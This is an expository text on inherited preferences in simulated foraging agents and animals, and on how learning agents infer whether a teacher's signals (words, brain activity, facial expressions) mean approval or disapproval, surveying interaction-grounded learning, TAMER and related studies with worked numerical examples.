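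To see what an inherited preference does, take an agent with a preference of −5 for one deadly option that has a reward of 20. At first the option counts as 10 − 5 = 5, against 10 for each of the others. If the agent tries it anyway and survives, the prediction error is 20 − 10 = 10, and the learned value rises by 0.3 × 10 = 3 to 13. After a second lucky escape it rises by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 to 15.1. The option now counts as 10.1, slightly more than the others, so two rewards have cancelled the bias. If the other nine options stay at 10, the chances of choosing this one are:

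| Rewards of 20 so far | Learned value | Value with bias | Chance without bias | Chance with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 10% | 0.07% |
| One | 13 | 8 | 69% | 1.5% |
| Two | 15.1 | 10.1 | 95% | 11% |

Half of all visits to the option are fatal, so only one agent in four would survive two visits and reach the bottom row. Without the bias, an agent that survives one visit is likely to go straight back. The bias keeps most agents from ever trying the option and makes the few that survive a visit slow to return.

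The inherited preferences that Lindström and colleagues call preparedness are not prepared learning in the strict sense, because they don't change how fast the agent learns. The learned value rises by 3 and then by 2.1 with or without the bias. The bias also differs from a starting value, which learning would gradually override. An agent that began with a learned value of 5 would reach 12.65 after two rewards and continue toward 20. The program instead adds the bias at the moment of choice, and the bias stays the same for life, so an option with a learned value of 20 still counts as 15. In the long run, the bias works much like a built-in dislike in the primary reward function.

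### Fewer deaths, less food

The inherited preferences sharply reduced deaths from dangerous options but generally reduced agents' total reward. Agents with strong preferences concentrated on a few options, which were not always the best, and sampled the others less when rewards changed. The preferences still evolved because an agent that lives longer has more chances to reproduce.

The strongest positive preferences grew as the number of deadly options increased. With seven deadly options out of ten, strongly favouring one safe option is probably easier to evolve than separate aversions to seven dangerous ones. The strongest negative preferences were about the same size whatever the danger, and they appeared even when nothing was deadly. Lindström and colleagues attribute this to something like random drift, which had little effect on foraging because learning could compensate. A strong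 inherited aversion is therefore poor evidence that the thing avoided was ever dangerous.

Agents with both kinds of social learning generally took over when the world was dangerous and its rewards changed, but inherited preferences still evolved in these populations. The two also interfered with each other. Selection for social learning was weaker in populations that could evolve preferences, especially where rewards never changed, because inherited preferences could then guide much of the agents' behavior without learning.

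Lindström and colleagues also ran populations in which all agents learned in the same way, to find out which kinds of learners benefited from inherited preferences. These preferences helped agents that learned only from their own choices, except in environments where rewards changed and no option was deadly. Such agents had no other way to acquire an aversion to a deadly option, because choosing it killed them. Learning from parents did not solve this problem by itself, since parents could pass on only what they had learned while alive.

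Agents that combined the two kinds of social learning could do much better. Under the simulation's rule, seeing one death lowers an option's value from 10 to 10 + 0.3 × (−1,000 − 10) = −293. The observer will almost never choose that option, and neither will children who inherit its learned values. For such agents, inherited preferences mostly hindered foraging when rewards changed, unless the world was extremely dangerous.

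In a last set of simulations, the deadly option changed occasionally. Inherited preferences contributed little here, and agents with both kinds of social learning dominated whether or not they also had inherited preferences. The chance of a change was 0.001. If that applied at each step, a danger typically lasted 1,000 steps, or at least 20 average lifetimes. This is long enough for a parent's knowledge to remain useful to its child, but evolution is slower. With about two births per step and a 0.25% chance that a birth changes the preference for a given option, a relevant mutation appears about once every 200 steps, and half of those go in the wrong direction. This result comes from ten simulations with a single deadly option, because populations facing more than one died out.

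### Fears that animals pick up from others

The simulated observers learned at the same rate about every option, but monkeys do not seem to. *Animal Learning as a Source of Developmental Bias* (Laland, Toyokawa and Oudman, 2019) reviews experiments by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook in which young laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys watched videos of other monkeys behaving fearfully. The young monkeys came to fear snake-like objects, but not flowers or a toy rabbit. This is closer to prepared learning than anything in the simulation, because the monkeys were not afraid of snakes until they had seen another monkey's reaction.

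The bias does not limit monkeys to fearing ancient dangers. In an earlier study, rhesus monkeys learned to fear kitchen utensils by a similar method. Blackbirds, which learn about predators by watching other birds mob them, can come to fear a plastic bottle. Laland and colleagues take this as a sign that blackbirds have not evolved a bias like the monkeys'. Lindström and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from related experiments, in which the birds learned to fear an unfamiliar model bird more strongly than the bottle. The two findings are compatible if blackbirds can learn to fear almost anything but learn some fears more easily.

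Laland and colleagues suggest that natural selection has made snakes more noticeable to monkeys without changing their general ability to learn from others' fear. Monkeys can then respond quickly to an old threat and still learn about new ones. If the bias works only by making snakes more noticeable, however, monkeys should also be quick to learn that a snake predicts something good. Experiments in which monkeys watch other monkeys show fear cannot test this prediction.

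### What a chick looks at first

Attention can shape what an animal learns before any cue has acquired a value. Newly hatched chicks are useful for studying this because they can walk and feed themselves almost immediately, and researchers can control everything they have seen. Versace and Vallortigara report that chicks with no experience of faces prefer approaching a pattern with two eye-like spots above a mouth-like one. Human babies a few hours old follow such a pattern with their eyes more readily than a scrambled or upside-down version.

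Chicks and human newborns also both prefer the movement of a walking animal to the same animal turning rigidly on its axis, and objects that start moving by themselves to objects that move only after something has touched them. Faces, walking and self-propulsion look different, but all tend to indicate that something is alive. Versace and Vallortigara think that social species may have a built-in system for finding social partners. They propose testing this on tortoises, which receive no care after hatching and so should have less use for such a system.

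John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that young animals come to recognize their caregivers through two mechanisms. CONSPEC directs the animal toward anything with the general features of a caregiver, and CONLERN learns what particular individuals look like. A chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it meets, so a bias toward faces and animal movement makes that object more likely to be its mother, without having to specify which hen she is.

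A bias toward attending to faces does not determine whether they are rewarding or threatening. Eye-like patterns can also make chickens freeze, as they do in front of a predator. In a learning agent, a bias that only directed attention would act like a higher learning rate (α) for faces, so the agent would learn about faces faster whether reward or punishment followed.

Preferences that seem built in may also depend on experience before birth. Ducklings prefer the calls of their own species partly because they heard their own calls inside the egg. A little experience is enough, since their hearing is already tuned to such sounds. The chicks' preference for faces is better evidence of an unlearned bias because an embryo has no chance to see a face.

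### Tuning how quickly memories fade

Evolution may also adjust how long an animal remembers something it has noticed. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, propose that much of the difference between animals' minds comes from settings like this and from the filters that determine what an animal attends to. They describe prepared learning as one example and cite the fruit-fly experiment in support.

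In Lotem and Halpern's model, a memory has a weight that rises each time the animal observes the thing again and falls between observations. If the weight reaches a threshold, the memory becomes permanent. Suppose each observation adds 1, the weight falls by 0.1 per minute, and the threshold is 4. Something the animal sees every five minutes becomes permanent within 30 to 40 minutes. Something it sees once an hour never does, because the weight returns to zero long before the next sighting. Lotem and Halpern compare this to a test of statistical significance, which discards coincidences and keeps what occurs too often to be an accident.

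The right settings depend on how often important events happen. If the weight fell by only 0.01 per minute, an hourly event would become permanent after eight hours, but so would any coincidence that recurred every hour. With the original settings, an animal that meets a predator twice a year would never remember it.

An animal can avoid this compromise by treating some things differently from others. The same rules apply to links between two things. For example, a link between taste and illness might gain 4 units from a single bout of sickness while other links gain 1, which would be prepared learning in the strict sense. Lotem and Halpern suggest that animals may also give extra weight to things that parents or companions draw attention to, or that accompany danger or a large reward. The flies show that selection can change what animals learn most easily, but not that it does so through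 weights and thresholds like these.

### When a bias helps and when it harms

The value of an inherited aversion depends on how likely the danger is to still exist and whether the agent could survive testing for it. Suppose an agent with an expected lifespan of 50 steps has a safe option worth 12 per step. A second option is worth 20 per step if it is harmless, but if it is deadly, each visit carries a 50% chance of death.

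An agent with a fixed aversion always takes the safe option and collects 50 × 12 = 600. An agent without one always takes the other option. It collects 50 × 20 = 1,000 if that option is harmless, but only about 20 on average before it dies if the option is deadly. The aversion therefore raises the agent's total by 580 if the option is deadly and lowers it by 400 if it is harmless. It raises the expected total whenever the chance that the option is deadly exceeds 400 / 980, or about 41%.

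Now suppose that the bad option only makes the agent ill. The agent gets nothing on its first visit, learns to avoid that option and returns to the safe one, so it loses only 12. The aversion then helps only if the chance of danger exceeds 400 / 412, or about 97%. In this case, the bad option is like Samuelson and Swinkels's poisonous mushroom, and a bias that speeds up learning will help the agent more than one that fixes its choice in advance.

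Biases can do harm even when the animal could easily find out that they are wrong. Lindström and colleagues mention an experiment in which pictures of snakes made people's decisions worse when the pictures did not reliably predict a mild electric shock. When Carter and two colleagues moved a feeder a short distance, flower bats first hovered at the blank wall where it had been, although they could see and smell the feeder nearby. The Natterer's bat attacked an empty round bowl 20 times and a square one full of rustling mealworms only twice. The bats had quickly learned something that was no longer true, and their bias toward one kind of cue made them slow to use other cues that would have led them to the food.

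A strong aversion is harder to correct because it keeps the agent from collecting evidence against it. With a preference of −5 and all learned values at 10, a simulated agent would try the option about once in 1,300 choices, or once in roughly 27 average lifetimes. If the danger had disappeared, an agent learning alone would almost certainly never discover this. An agent that can watch others would need to see only two rewards of 20 to cancel the bias, at no risk to itself, provided some other agent tried the option.

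## Can an agent work out whether a cue means good or bad?

A newly hatched chick's preference for faces directs its attention, but the chick cannot learn from that preference alone whether a face signals something good or bad. An artificial agent with a similar interest in its teacher might notice one expression after some of its actions and a different one after the rest, and still not know which one means approval. This problem is called *sign ambiguity*, because the data are equally consistent with a cue meaning "good" or "bad".

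Designers usually avoid the problem by fixing the meaning of each signal in advance, or by running a calibration phase in which a person produces signals whose meaning the experimenter already knows. Calibrating a brain-computer interface, which reads a person's judgements or commands from their brain activity, can take 30 to 40 minutes. Under some conditions, an agent can learn both the task and the meaning of the teacher's signals without anyone labelling the signals, even though learning either seems to require knowing the other first.

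### "Dog" and "cat" in a T-shaped world

*Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) uses a T-shaped world of seven squares to explain how an agent can work out whether a signal means good or bad. The agent can move up, down, left and right. It knows that the teacher wants it to reach one of the two ends of the crossbar, but not which one. After each move, the teacher gives a signal that means either "correct" or "incorrect", and the agent does not know which signal is which.

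The signals in the original example are points on a plane, but words work just as well. Grizou, in *An intriguing AI paradigm*, says that a person could teach one of his robots with "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect. Suppose the teacher does this and wants the agent to go to the left end:

| Move | Teacher's word | Meaning if the goal is on the left | Meaning if the goal is on the right |
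|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Dog | Correct | Incorrect |
| Right | Cat | Incorrect | Correct |
| Up | Dog | Correct | Correct |
| Down | Cat | Incorrect | Incorrect |

An agent that moves only left and right sees only the first two rows. Either the goal is on the left and "dog" means correct, or the goal is on the right and "dog" means incorrect. Both readings fit those rows, and more left and right moves will never show which is true. An agent that moves only up and down the trunk learns that "dog" means correct, since going up leads to both ends, but not where the goal is.

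The agent can answer both questions by moving in all four directions. If the goal were on the right, "dog" would mean incorrect after a move to the left and correct after a move up. The agent can rule this out if it assumes that the teacher has one goal in mind and always uses the same signal for the same thing.

Grizou's *The Open Vault Challenge* (2019) is a puzzle built on the same principle. A vault shows some digits in yellow and the others in grey, and the user presses a button for the colour of the digit they have in mind. At the harder levels, the buttons have no colours and the user decides what each one means. The first press then gives no information, and each later press shows only whether the digit has changed colour, so identifying one of ten digits takes five presses instead of the four needed with coloured buttons. If two digits were shown in opposite colours every time, they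 could not be distinguished without coloured buttons.

### Measuring consistency

Real signals are noisy, so an agent can rarely rule out a task because of one contradiction. Grizou and colleagues instead score how well the signals fit together under each candidate task:

1. The program labels every past signal "correct" or "incorrect", according to what the task implies about the move that came before it.
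2. It sets one signal aside and trains a classifier on the others.
3. It checks how well the classifier predicts the label of the signal it set aside.
4. It repeats this for every signal and multiplies the results.

The classifier predicts the labels of all four moves in the table correctly if the goal is on the left, and gets all four wrong if the goal is on the right. For example, suppose the goal is on the right and the program sets aside the move up. The only other "dog" came after the move left, which was incorrect, so the classifier predicts "incorrect" for the move up, which should be correct. The actual score uses probabilities and allows for the classifier's error rate. The agent accepts a task when that task's score is more than nine times that of every other candidate. It can then treat the old signals as labelled, which makes the next task quicker to learn.

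The agent also has to choose informative moves. If it has mostly moved left and right, it should try moving up or down, and vice versa. Grizou and colleagues therefore have it prefer moves for which the expected signal differs most across the candidate tasks. This accounts for uncertainty about both what the teacher wants and what the signals mean.

They tested the method on a five-by-five grid in which any of the 25 squares could be the goal. This grid has no move that means the same thing for every possible goal, as up does in the T, but standing still comes close because it is wrong everywhere except at the goal. With artificial signals, the planning method found the first goal faster than random moves or a method that considered only uncertainty about the task. An agent that always headed for the likeliest goal rarely collected enough evidence to decide. Performance depended most on how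 distinct the two kinds of signal were. The agent completed over 30 tasks on average in 500 steps when a trained classifier could tell the signals apart more than 90% of the time. When the classifier's accuracy was below 60%, the agent could not identify even one task.

The team then used recordings of brain activity from an earlier experiment, in which people watched a device move towards or away from a target and silently judged each move. In one run, the agent identified its first goal after 85 steps and its second after 134, while a standard calibration would have taken 400 steps before the agent could start. The first goal it identified was always right. Agents with a calibrated classifier were right between 23% and 76% of the time, depending on the quality of the signals and the length of the calibration. Part of this difference comes from the design of the comparison, because the calibrated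 classifiers stopped learning when calibration ended.

A person might change their signals when the agent seems not to understand, and tests on recordings would miss this. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues therefore tested the approach live with eight people in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (2015). The participants could control the device from the start without calibration, and the system seemed to work about as well as calibrated ones.

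### Two wrongs that look right

Listing the possible tasks is practical for a grid, but not for an assistant that might receive any request. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) use no such list in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*. In each round, the agent observes a context, chooses one of several actions and receives feedback, such as a gesture or a brain signal. It never sees the reward, which is either 0 or 1. It has to learn a policy together with a *reward decoder*, a function that estimates the reward from the feedback as a number between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues assume that the feedback depends only on the hidden reward, so a person shows approval in the same way whatever the context and the action.

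The agent looks for the policy and decoder that maximize the difference in decoded reward between its policy and a policy known to be bad, such as choosing at random. Maximizing decoded reward alone wouldn't work, because a decoder that outputs 1 for everything would achieve the maximum whatever the policy.

Let V(π) be the true average reward of policy π, and let ψ₁ and ψ₀ be the decoder's average output when the true reward is 1 and 0. The average decoded reward of π is

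V(π) ψ₁ + (1 − V(π)) ψ₀ = ψ₀ + V(π) (ψ₁ − ψ₀).

Subtracting the same expression for the bad policy removes the first ψ₀, and leaves

objective = [V(π) − V(bad)] × (ψ₁ − ψ₀).

The agent can estimate the product of two factors: how much better the policy is than the bad one, and how good the decoder is. It cannot measure either factor separately. If the decoder is good, a better policy gives a higher product.

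Unfortunately, two negative factors also give a positive product. An agent that mistakes frowns for smiles, and does everything it can to earn frowns, has a policy worse than random and a decoder of negative quality. By its own measure it is doing well. Suppose that only one action is right in each context and that the decoder's quality is 0.8, or −0.8 when it is reversed. The two solutions then score as follows:

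| Number of actions | Average reward of random choice | Right solution | Reversed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72 | −0.10 × −0.8 = 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.53 | −0.33 × −0.8 = 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 | −0.50 × −0.8 = 0.40 |

With ten actions, the right solution scores far higher because an agent can beat random choice by much more than it can fall short of it. With two actions, the solutions tie, and more data will not separate them. If nine of the ten actions were right, the scores in the first row would be swapped, and the agent would confidently choose the reversed solution.

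Xie and colleagues therefore require the right solution to score higher than V(bad) by some margin. A reversed solution cannot score above V(bad), because no policy earns less than zero and no decoder has a quality below −1. The requirement means that random actions must be wrong more often than right.

### Learning from images of digits

In a test of the method, the agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and guesses which digit it is. It then receives an image of a 1 if it is right or a 0 if it is wrong, but nobody tells it what this second image means. After 60,000 examples, it recognized 82% of new digits. An agent that received the reward itself reached 86%, and one trained on the correct labels reached 91%.

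The agent could have solved this version by sorting the feedback images into two groups and assuming that the smaller group meant success. Xie and colleagues designed a harder set of ten environments in which the feedback alone cannot show which digit means success. In the first, a correct guess produces an image of a 0, and a wrong guess produces any of the other nine digits with equal probability. In the second, a 1 means success, and so on. Random guesses are right one time in ten, so every digit makes up a tenth of the feedback in all ten environments. The environments differ only in how the feedback relates to the image and the guess, and the product of policy and decoder captures this relationship.

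In theory, the reversed solution scores lower than the correct one whenever there are enough actions and enough data. In practice, training easily got stuck on it, because small changes to either the policy or the decoder lowered the score. Xie and colleagues restarted training when the score stayed too low. They also reversed the decoder if it classified more than half of the feedback from random actions as good. This check relies on the same assumption about random actions and works only on data from them. Once an agent is competent, most of its feedback should be good, so the check would reverse a correct decoder.

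### Two worlds with the same signals

A person's reaction often depends on what the agent did as well as on whether they liked it. For example, when someone watches a computer guess the number they are thinking of, their brain activity reflects both the number on the screen and their judgement of it. The 2021 method can fail badly in such cases. Suppose the contexts and actions are each numbered from 1 to 10, and the right action is always the one whose number matches the context. The feedback is the action's number if the action is wrong, and the next number up if it is right, with 10 followed by 1. The right policy then scores zero with every decoder. Always choosing action 1 scores 0.8 with a decoder that counts a feedback of 1 as good, although that action is wrong nine times in ten.

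Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, train a separate decoder for each action. One function predicts the reward from the context, and another decodes it from the feedback. They train the two functions to agree when the context and feedback occurred together, and to disagree when the pairs have been shuffled. This sorts the feedback for each action into two classes, but does not show which class is good.

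Even a cleverer algorithm could not work out from the same data whether a cue means good or bad. Xie and colleagues show this with a pair of environments. The second swaps the two rewards of the first and also swaps the feedback that goes with each. For example, one teacher smiles at right answers and the other smiles at wrong ones, but they disagree about which answers are right, so they smile at the same answers. An agent gets the same data from both teachers, so it must behave the same way with both. If its average reward is 0.9 with one, it is 0.1 with the other. Every learner therefore averages 0.5 across the pair, the same as guessing at random.

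To tell the two environments apart, the agent needs information that is not in the data. Xie and colleagues give it a baseline policy for each action and tell it whether the action is right clearly more or clearly less than half the time when that policy chooses it. In their experiments, they used random choice as the baseline and tasks in which no answer was correct more than half the time.

In the classification tasks, the feedback consisted of the agent's action and the reward, with no indication of which was which. The agent had to use brain signals, generated by a simulator based on real scans, to guess which of three digits a person was imagining.

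| Test | 2021 method | 2022 method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 classification tasks | 16% | 36% | 58% with the true reward |
| The 83 largest of these | 12% | 50% | 58% with the true reward |
| Simulated brain signals, 1% noise | 33% | 89% | 33% by chance |
| Simulated brain signals, 10% noise | 33% | 64% | 33% by chance |

On the classification tasks, the 2021 method did worse than always giving the same answer, which was right about a quarter of the time. So an agent that relies on a false assumption about its teacher can do worse than one that ignores the teacher. The 2022 method needs a lot of data, at least partly because it has to learn a decoder and determine a sign for every action.

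### Teachers who differ

A smile may show approval from one person and sarcasm from another. In *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) let the meaning of feedback depend on the context, which can include who is giving it. Their agent first acts at random, then learns to guess from the context and the feedback which action it took. Suppose one of ten actions is right. If the feedback means approval, the agent must have taken the right action, so a well-trained agent can identify it with certainty. If the feedback means disapproval, the agent took one of the other nine, each with a probability of about 11%. The agent can therefore treat a cue as good if it narrows down which action the agent took.

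This again requires good actions to be rare. The expected rewards of all the actions must add up to less than half the number of actions, and the best action must be good enough to stand out. If there were only two actions and one was right, either kind of feedback would narrow the choice to one action, so the method couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

In the test with digits, a right guess produced an image of the next digit up and a wrong guess an image of the next digit down. An image of a 4 meant success if the original digit was a 3 and failure if it was a 5. The better algorithm reached 90% accuracy. In a second test, the agent chose from five answers to a question, one good and four bad, and saw only a user's comment. It learned to choose well. A language model wrote these comments after being told whether the user was satisfied, so they were probably clearer than those of real users.

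Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, address noisy feedback by training the decoder so that, once its estimate of the reward is known, the feedback gives as little further information as possible about the context and the action. A second term in the training objective keeps the estimate informative. Their method outperforms the 2021 method when feedback is noisy. But both terms measure only how strongly variables are related, so swapping "good" and "bad" leaves them unchanged. Even a better decoder of this kind would need another source of information to determine which value means "good".

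Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extended the theory to multi-step tasks that give feedback only at the end. They tested it in a small world with two contexts. In one, the feedback was equal to the reward, and in the other it was reversed. The agent was not told about the reversal, but after 40,000 episodes it earned about 0.70 per episode, compared with 0.729 for the best possible policy. In a test on restaurant and film bookings, it reached 0.95 out of 1.

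In longer tasks, an agent can reach a situation where every action leads to the same result, such as a conversation that has gone so badly that no reply will rescue it. Because the feedback is the same whatever the agent does, the agent can't tell whether the situation is good or bad. Zhang and colleagues have the designer supply the situation's value, for example zero when a chatbot can only answer "I don't know".

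### A belief that data cannot change

A built-in sign need not be absolute. A designer could give the agent a prior belief, say a 60% probability that "dog" means correct, and let it update this belief by Bayes' rule:

P(good | data) / P(bad | data) = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [P(data | good) / P(data | bad)].

Normally, the last factor moves further from 1 as data accumulate, until the starting belief hardly matters. When the data are symmetric, they are equally probable under both meanings, so the last factor is exactly 1 and the belief stays at 60% however many signals arrive.

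This happens in the T-shaped world if the agent considers both ends equally likely to hold the goal and moves only left and right. It becomes certain that either the goal is on the left and "dog" is good, or the goal is on the right and "dog" is bad, but its probability for the first reading stays at 60%. It therefore goes left, as it would if the probability were 51%. When the data are symmetric, even a very slight bias decides everything the agent does, and the agent never finds out whether the bias was right.

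A single informative signal changes this. Suppose the teacher uses the wrong word one time in ten, and the agent moves up and hears "dog". This is nine times as likely if "dog" means correct as if it means wrong, so the odds that it means correct rise from 1.5 to 13.5, and the agent's belief rises from 60% to 93%. An agent that started out 60% sure of the opposite would be 86% sure that "dog" means correct after the same signal.

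An agent can also use what it knows about the goal to infer whether a cue means good or bad. Suppose the agent thinks that the left end is 70% likely to be the goal and that the teacher makes no mistakes. When it moves left and hears "dog", its belief that "dog" means correct rises from 60% to 78%. Further moves left or right add nothing, because the agent has already used all it knew about the goal.

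### What can break the tie

Any agent that learns what a cue means must therefore start with something that treats good and bad differently. It can be much weaker than a built-in liking for smiles. These are the main options:

| Tie-breaker | What the agent needs beforehand | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired sign | "Smiles are good" | This teacher's smiles mean something else |
| Pairing with a known reward | Some other reward whose sign is already fixed | The reward is rare, or unrelated to what the teacher thinks |
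| Shared set of possible tasks | A list that includes the teacher's goal | The goal is missing, or the list also contains its mirror image |
| Random actions mostly wrong | Knowledge that right actions are scarce | Half or more of the actions are right |

A hard-wired sign is the only tie-breaker that works before the agent has any experience. Experience can correct the sign if the designer builds it in as a starting value or a prior belief instead of a primary reward, but only if another tie-breaker provides evidence.

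Animals usually learn what a neutral cue means when it is paired with a known reward, and calibration deliberately does the same for an artificial agent. If a cue agrees with the reward 80% of the time, each agreement multiplies the odds that the agent has the right sign by four. Three agreements in a row turn even odds into 64 to 1, and would move an agent that was 90% sure of the wrong sign to 88% belief in the right one. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), the designers trained a decoder for brain signals before the robot began to learn from them. For several of the participants, the robot eventually did about as well with this feedback as with detailed task rewards, while rare task rewards alone had worked poorly.

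A shared set of tasks contains no information about smiles, but it can still help an agent work out what a smile means. This is because a wrong goal usually implies that the teacher was inconsistent, as it did when "dog" followed both a move left and a move up. The method can fail if another goal is the mirror image of the true one, so that every correct move becomes incorrect and vice versa. One action with the same value under both goals, such as moving up in the T, is enough to prevent this, provided the agent tries it.

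An agent that assumes random actions are mostly wrong needs no list, and it can learn what the cues mean quickly. Suppose it tries nine random actions, receives one of two clear cues after each, and takes the rarer cue to mean "good". If one action in ten is right, the agent interprets the cues correctly 99.9% of the time. If one in three is right, accuracy falls to 86%. Grizou and colleagues describe a related method for spelling by brain activity. Only one event in six produces the response that marks the user's choice, so its rarity helps the software recognize it.

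But the assumption is easy to violate. In the standard calibration sessions that Grizou and colleagues used for comparison, 80% of the signals meant "correct", so an agent that took the rarer signal to be the good one would have learned everything backwards. A teacher who gives a beginner easy tasks or praises every small step creates the same problem.

If the meaning of a smile varies from teacher to teacher, an outer loop cannot usefully fix whether it means good or bad. It can still select for traits that can stay useful when the meaning changes, such as a good list of likely goals, a habit of trying informative actions, or the expectation that most random actions are wrong.

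Prepared learning in the strict sense does not determine whether a cue means good or bad, because associability sets only how fast the cue's value changes, while the outcome sets the direction. If the agent receives no reward or punishment that it can already recognize, the value of a smile stays at zero, however high its associability. A high associability for teacher cues would let an agent learn quickly from whatever does reveal the sign, but the agent would learn the wrong sign just as quickly from a misleading coincidence.

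## Agents that treat faces, gestures and voices as reward

When an agent learns from people's reactions, it can be unclear whether a reaction should count as positive or negative reward. Researchers have mostly resolved this by supplying the sign themselves. Some assign a happy face a reward of +1. Others have the agent learn what a face or gesture means from a reward it already has, or train a reward decoder on people they know want the agent to succeed. These choices affect which mistakes the agent can later correct.

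### From button presses to faces

In TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The designer sets the first key to +1 and the second to −1. The agent uses these presses to train a model that predicts how the person would judge each action in each state. In the original version, the agent then picks the action it predicts the person will rate highest.

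People take time to react, so the agent has often taken another action by the time a press arrives. TAMER therefore divides the credit for each press among the most recent actions, according to how likely each delay is. If people react to the latest action 30% of the time, the one before it 60% and the one before that 10%, the three actions get those shares of the credit.

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) used TAMER to train an agent on a version of Super Mario Bros. With Li as the trainer, the agent scored 120 points after 12 rounds. A standard agent that learned from the game's score needed about 500 rounds to do as well, and one with a better description of the game needed about 50.

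But people soon press the keys less. In a study by Li and colleagues, 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, each trained an agent for up to 15 minutes. Their feedback rose at first and then fell sharply. The researchers filmed the visitors to see whether facial expressions could replace the keys. They told some visitors that their expressions would also train the agent, although only the keys did. They also showed some a leaderboard of the family members or friends training alongside them.

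The researchers then cut out two seconds of video around each of about 207,000 key presses, and trained a neural network to tell from the face which key the person had pressed. On people it had not seen before, it was right this often:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% |
| Told that expressions count | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Random guessing was right about half the time. The sign of the reward comes from key presses, so the network treats an expression as bad if other people mostly pressed the −1 key while making it.

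Li and colleagues trained the agent on replays of the recorded sessions, not on live faces, and replaced each key press with the network's guess. In the condition with 78% accuracy, the agent's score reached about 10, compared with about 20 when it was given the true value, good or bad, of each press. In the other three conditions, it did only a little better than with random feedback. The replay also used the key presses to identify when a face was worth reading, which an agent without keys would have to work out for itself.

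In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) had a small robot car learn live from a person's face while it explored a maze. Software sorted the face into one of eight expressions. The designers set the signs by hand, counting a happy face as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness as −1. The software confused good feedback with bad about 15% of the time, but the car still learned the maze.

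Random errors like these do limited harm. If each signal has a probability *e* of flipping, the average signal shrinks to 1 − 2*e* of its true size, here 70%, and keeps its sign as long as *e* is below one half. A person who always smiles when the car goes wrong is a bigger problem, because the error is the same every time and more data only reinforce it.

DQN-TAMER has some protection against this. It learns one set of estimates from the task reward and another from the person's feedback, and adds them together to choose an action. At every step it multiplies the weight on the feedback estimates by 0.9999, which halves that weight about every 6,900 steps, so a wrong sign would gradually lose its influence. In simulated tasks where the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, the agent kept improving, while one that relied on feedback alone stagnated. But a program generated this feedback from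 the agent's distance to its goal. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), real people's feedback leans positive, changes over time and depends on how the agent is currently behaving, so such tests may not be representative.

### A face that predicts a button press

In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) made a button press a negative reward and let the agent learn whether the user's facial expressions were good or bad signs. In their simulated task, inspired by prosthetic arms, the agent has to choose the grip that its user wants for each object. When it does something wrong, the user presses the button, which gives the agent a reward of −5 and sends it back to the start. It receives no other reward.

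The agent observes only 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth. It learns how much future reward to expect from each action given the user's expression, so expressions gain learned value much as a click does for a rat that hears it before food. Since every reward is either −5 or 0, the agent can never expect more than zero, and an approving face becomes attractive only because button presses rarely follow it. The agent learned to keep changing its grip until the user looked pleased before reaching for the object.

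In the hardest test, each of 15 episodes used an object the agent had never encountered. The user pressed the button 137.4 times on average with the agent that watched the face, compared with 623.6 times with an agent that could observe the object and grip but not the face. This test was especially hard for the second agent because each new object had a new label, so it could not carry over what it had learned. When there were only two grips to choose from, the second agent did better than the first. All the data came from one well-trained user, who did not know which agent was learning but had been told to be as expressive as possible.

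The user could choose any clear, repeatable expressions. Someone who frowned to show approval could have trained this agent, but would have misled Arakawa and colleagues' car. The agent still has a strong built-in bias, because it can learn about faces but not about objects. This bias is more like a chick's attention to faces than prepared learning in the strict sense.

### Watching people who have money at stake

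The people in these studies knew they were teaching. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, wanted to use the reactions people have even when they aren't trying to teach. Their method first learns a mapping from reactions to reward in a task where the researchers know the reward. An agent then uses the mapping in a task where it doesn't know the reward.

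To make people care about the first task, the researchers paid them according to how well the agent did. Each of 17 participants, mostly computer science students, received $12 in poker chips and spent $4 of it per session to lease a simulated taxi. They earned $6 for every passenger it picked up, and lost $1 when it hit a roadblock and $5 when it hit a parked car. The taxi sometimes headed for passengers and sometimes for one of the obstacles, and could change its plan at any step. The participants knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions. A reaction counts as good if people tended to have it when they had just gained money.

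The mapping works in three steps:

1. Software measures the position of the head and the activity of individual facial muscles in each frame of video.
2. A program calculates how quickly the head position is changing, which helps it pick up nods and shakes.
3. A small neural network takes a short series of these measurements, beginning at the moment of the event, and outputs the probabilities that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5.

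The network receives no information about the taxi or its surroundings, so the researchers could use it for other tasks. They also tried to predict subtler quantities from faces, such as how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour, but none of these attempts worked on new data.

A single reaction is weak evidence, so the agent combines many. The three rewards can be matched to the three kinds of object in six ways, and the agent keeps a probability for each matching. Suppose the taxi hits a blue object, and the network gives a 50% probability to +6 and 25% to each of the other rewards. Every matching in which blue is worth +6 becomes twice as likely relative to the rest. If the reactions are independent, five like this shift the odds by a factor of 32.

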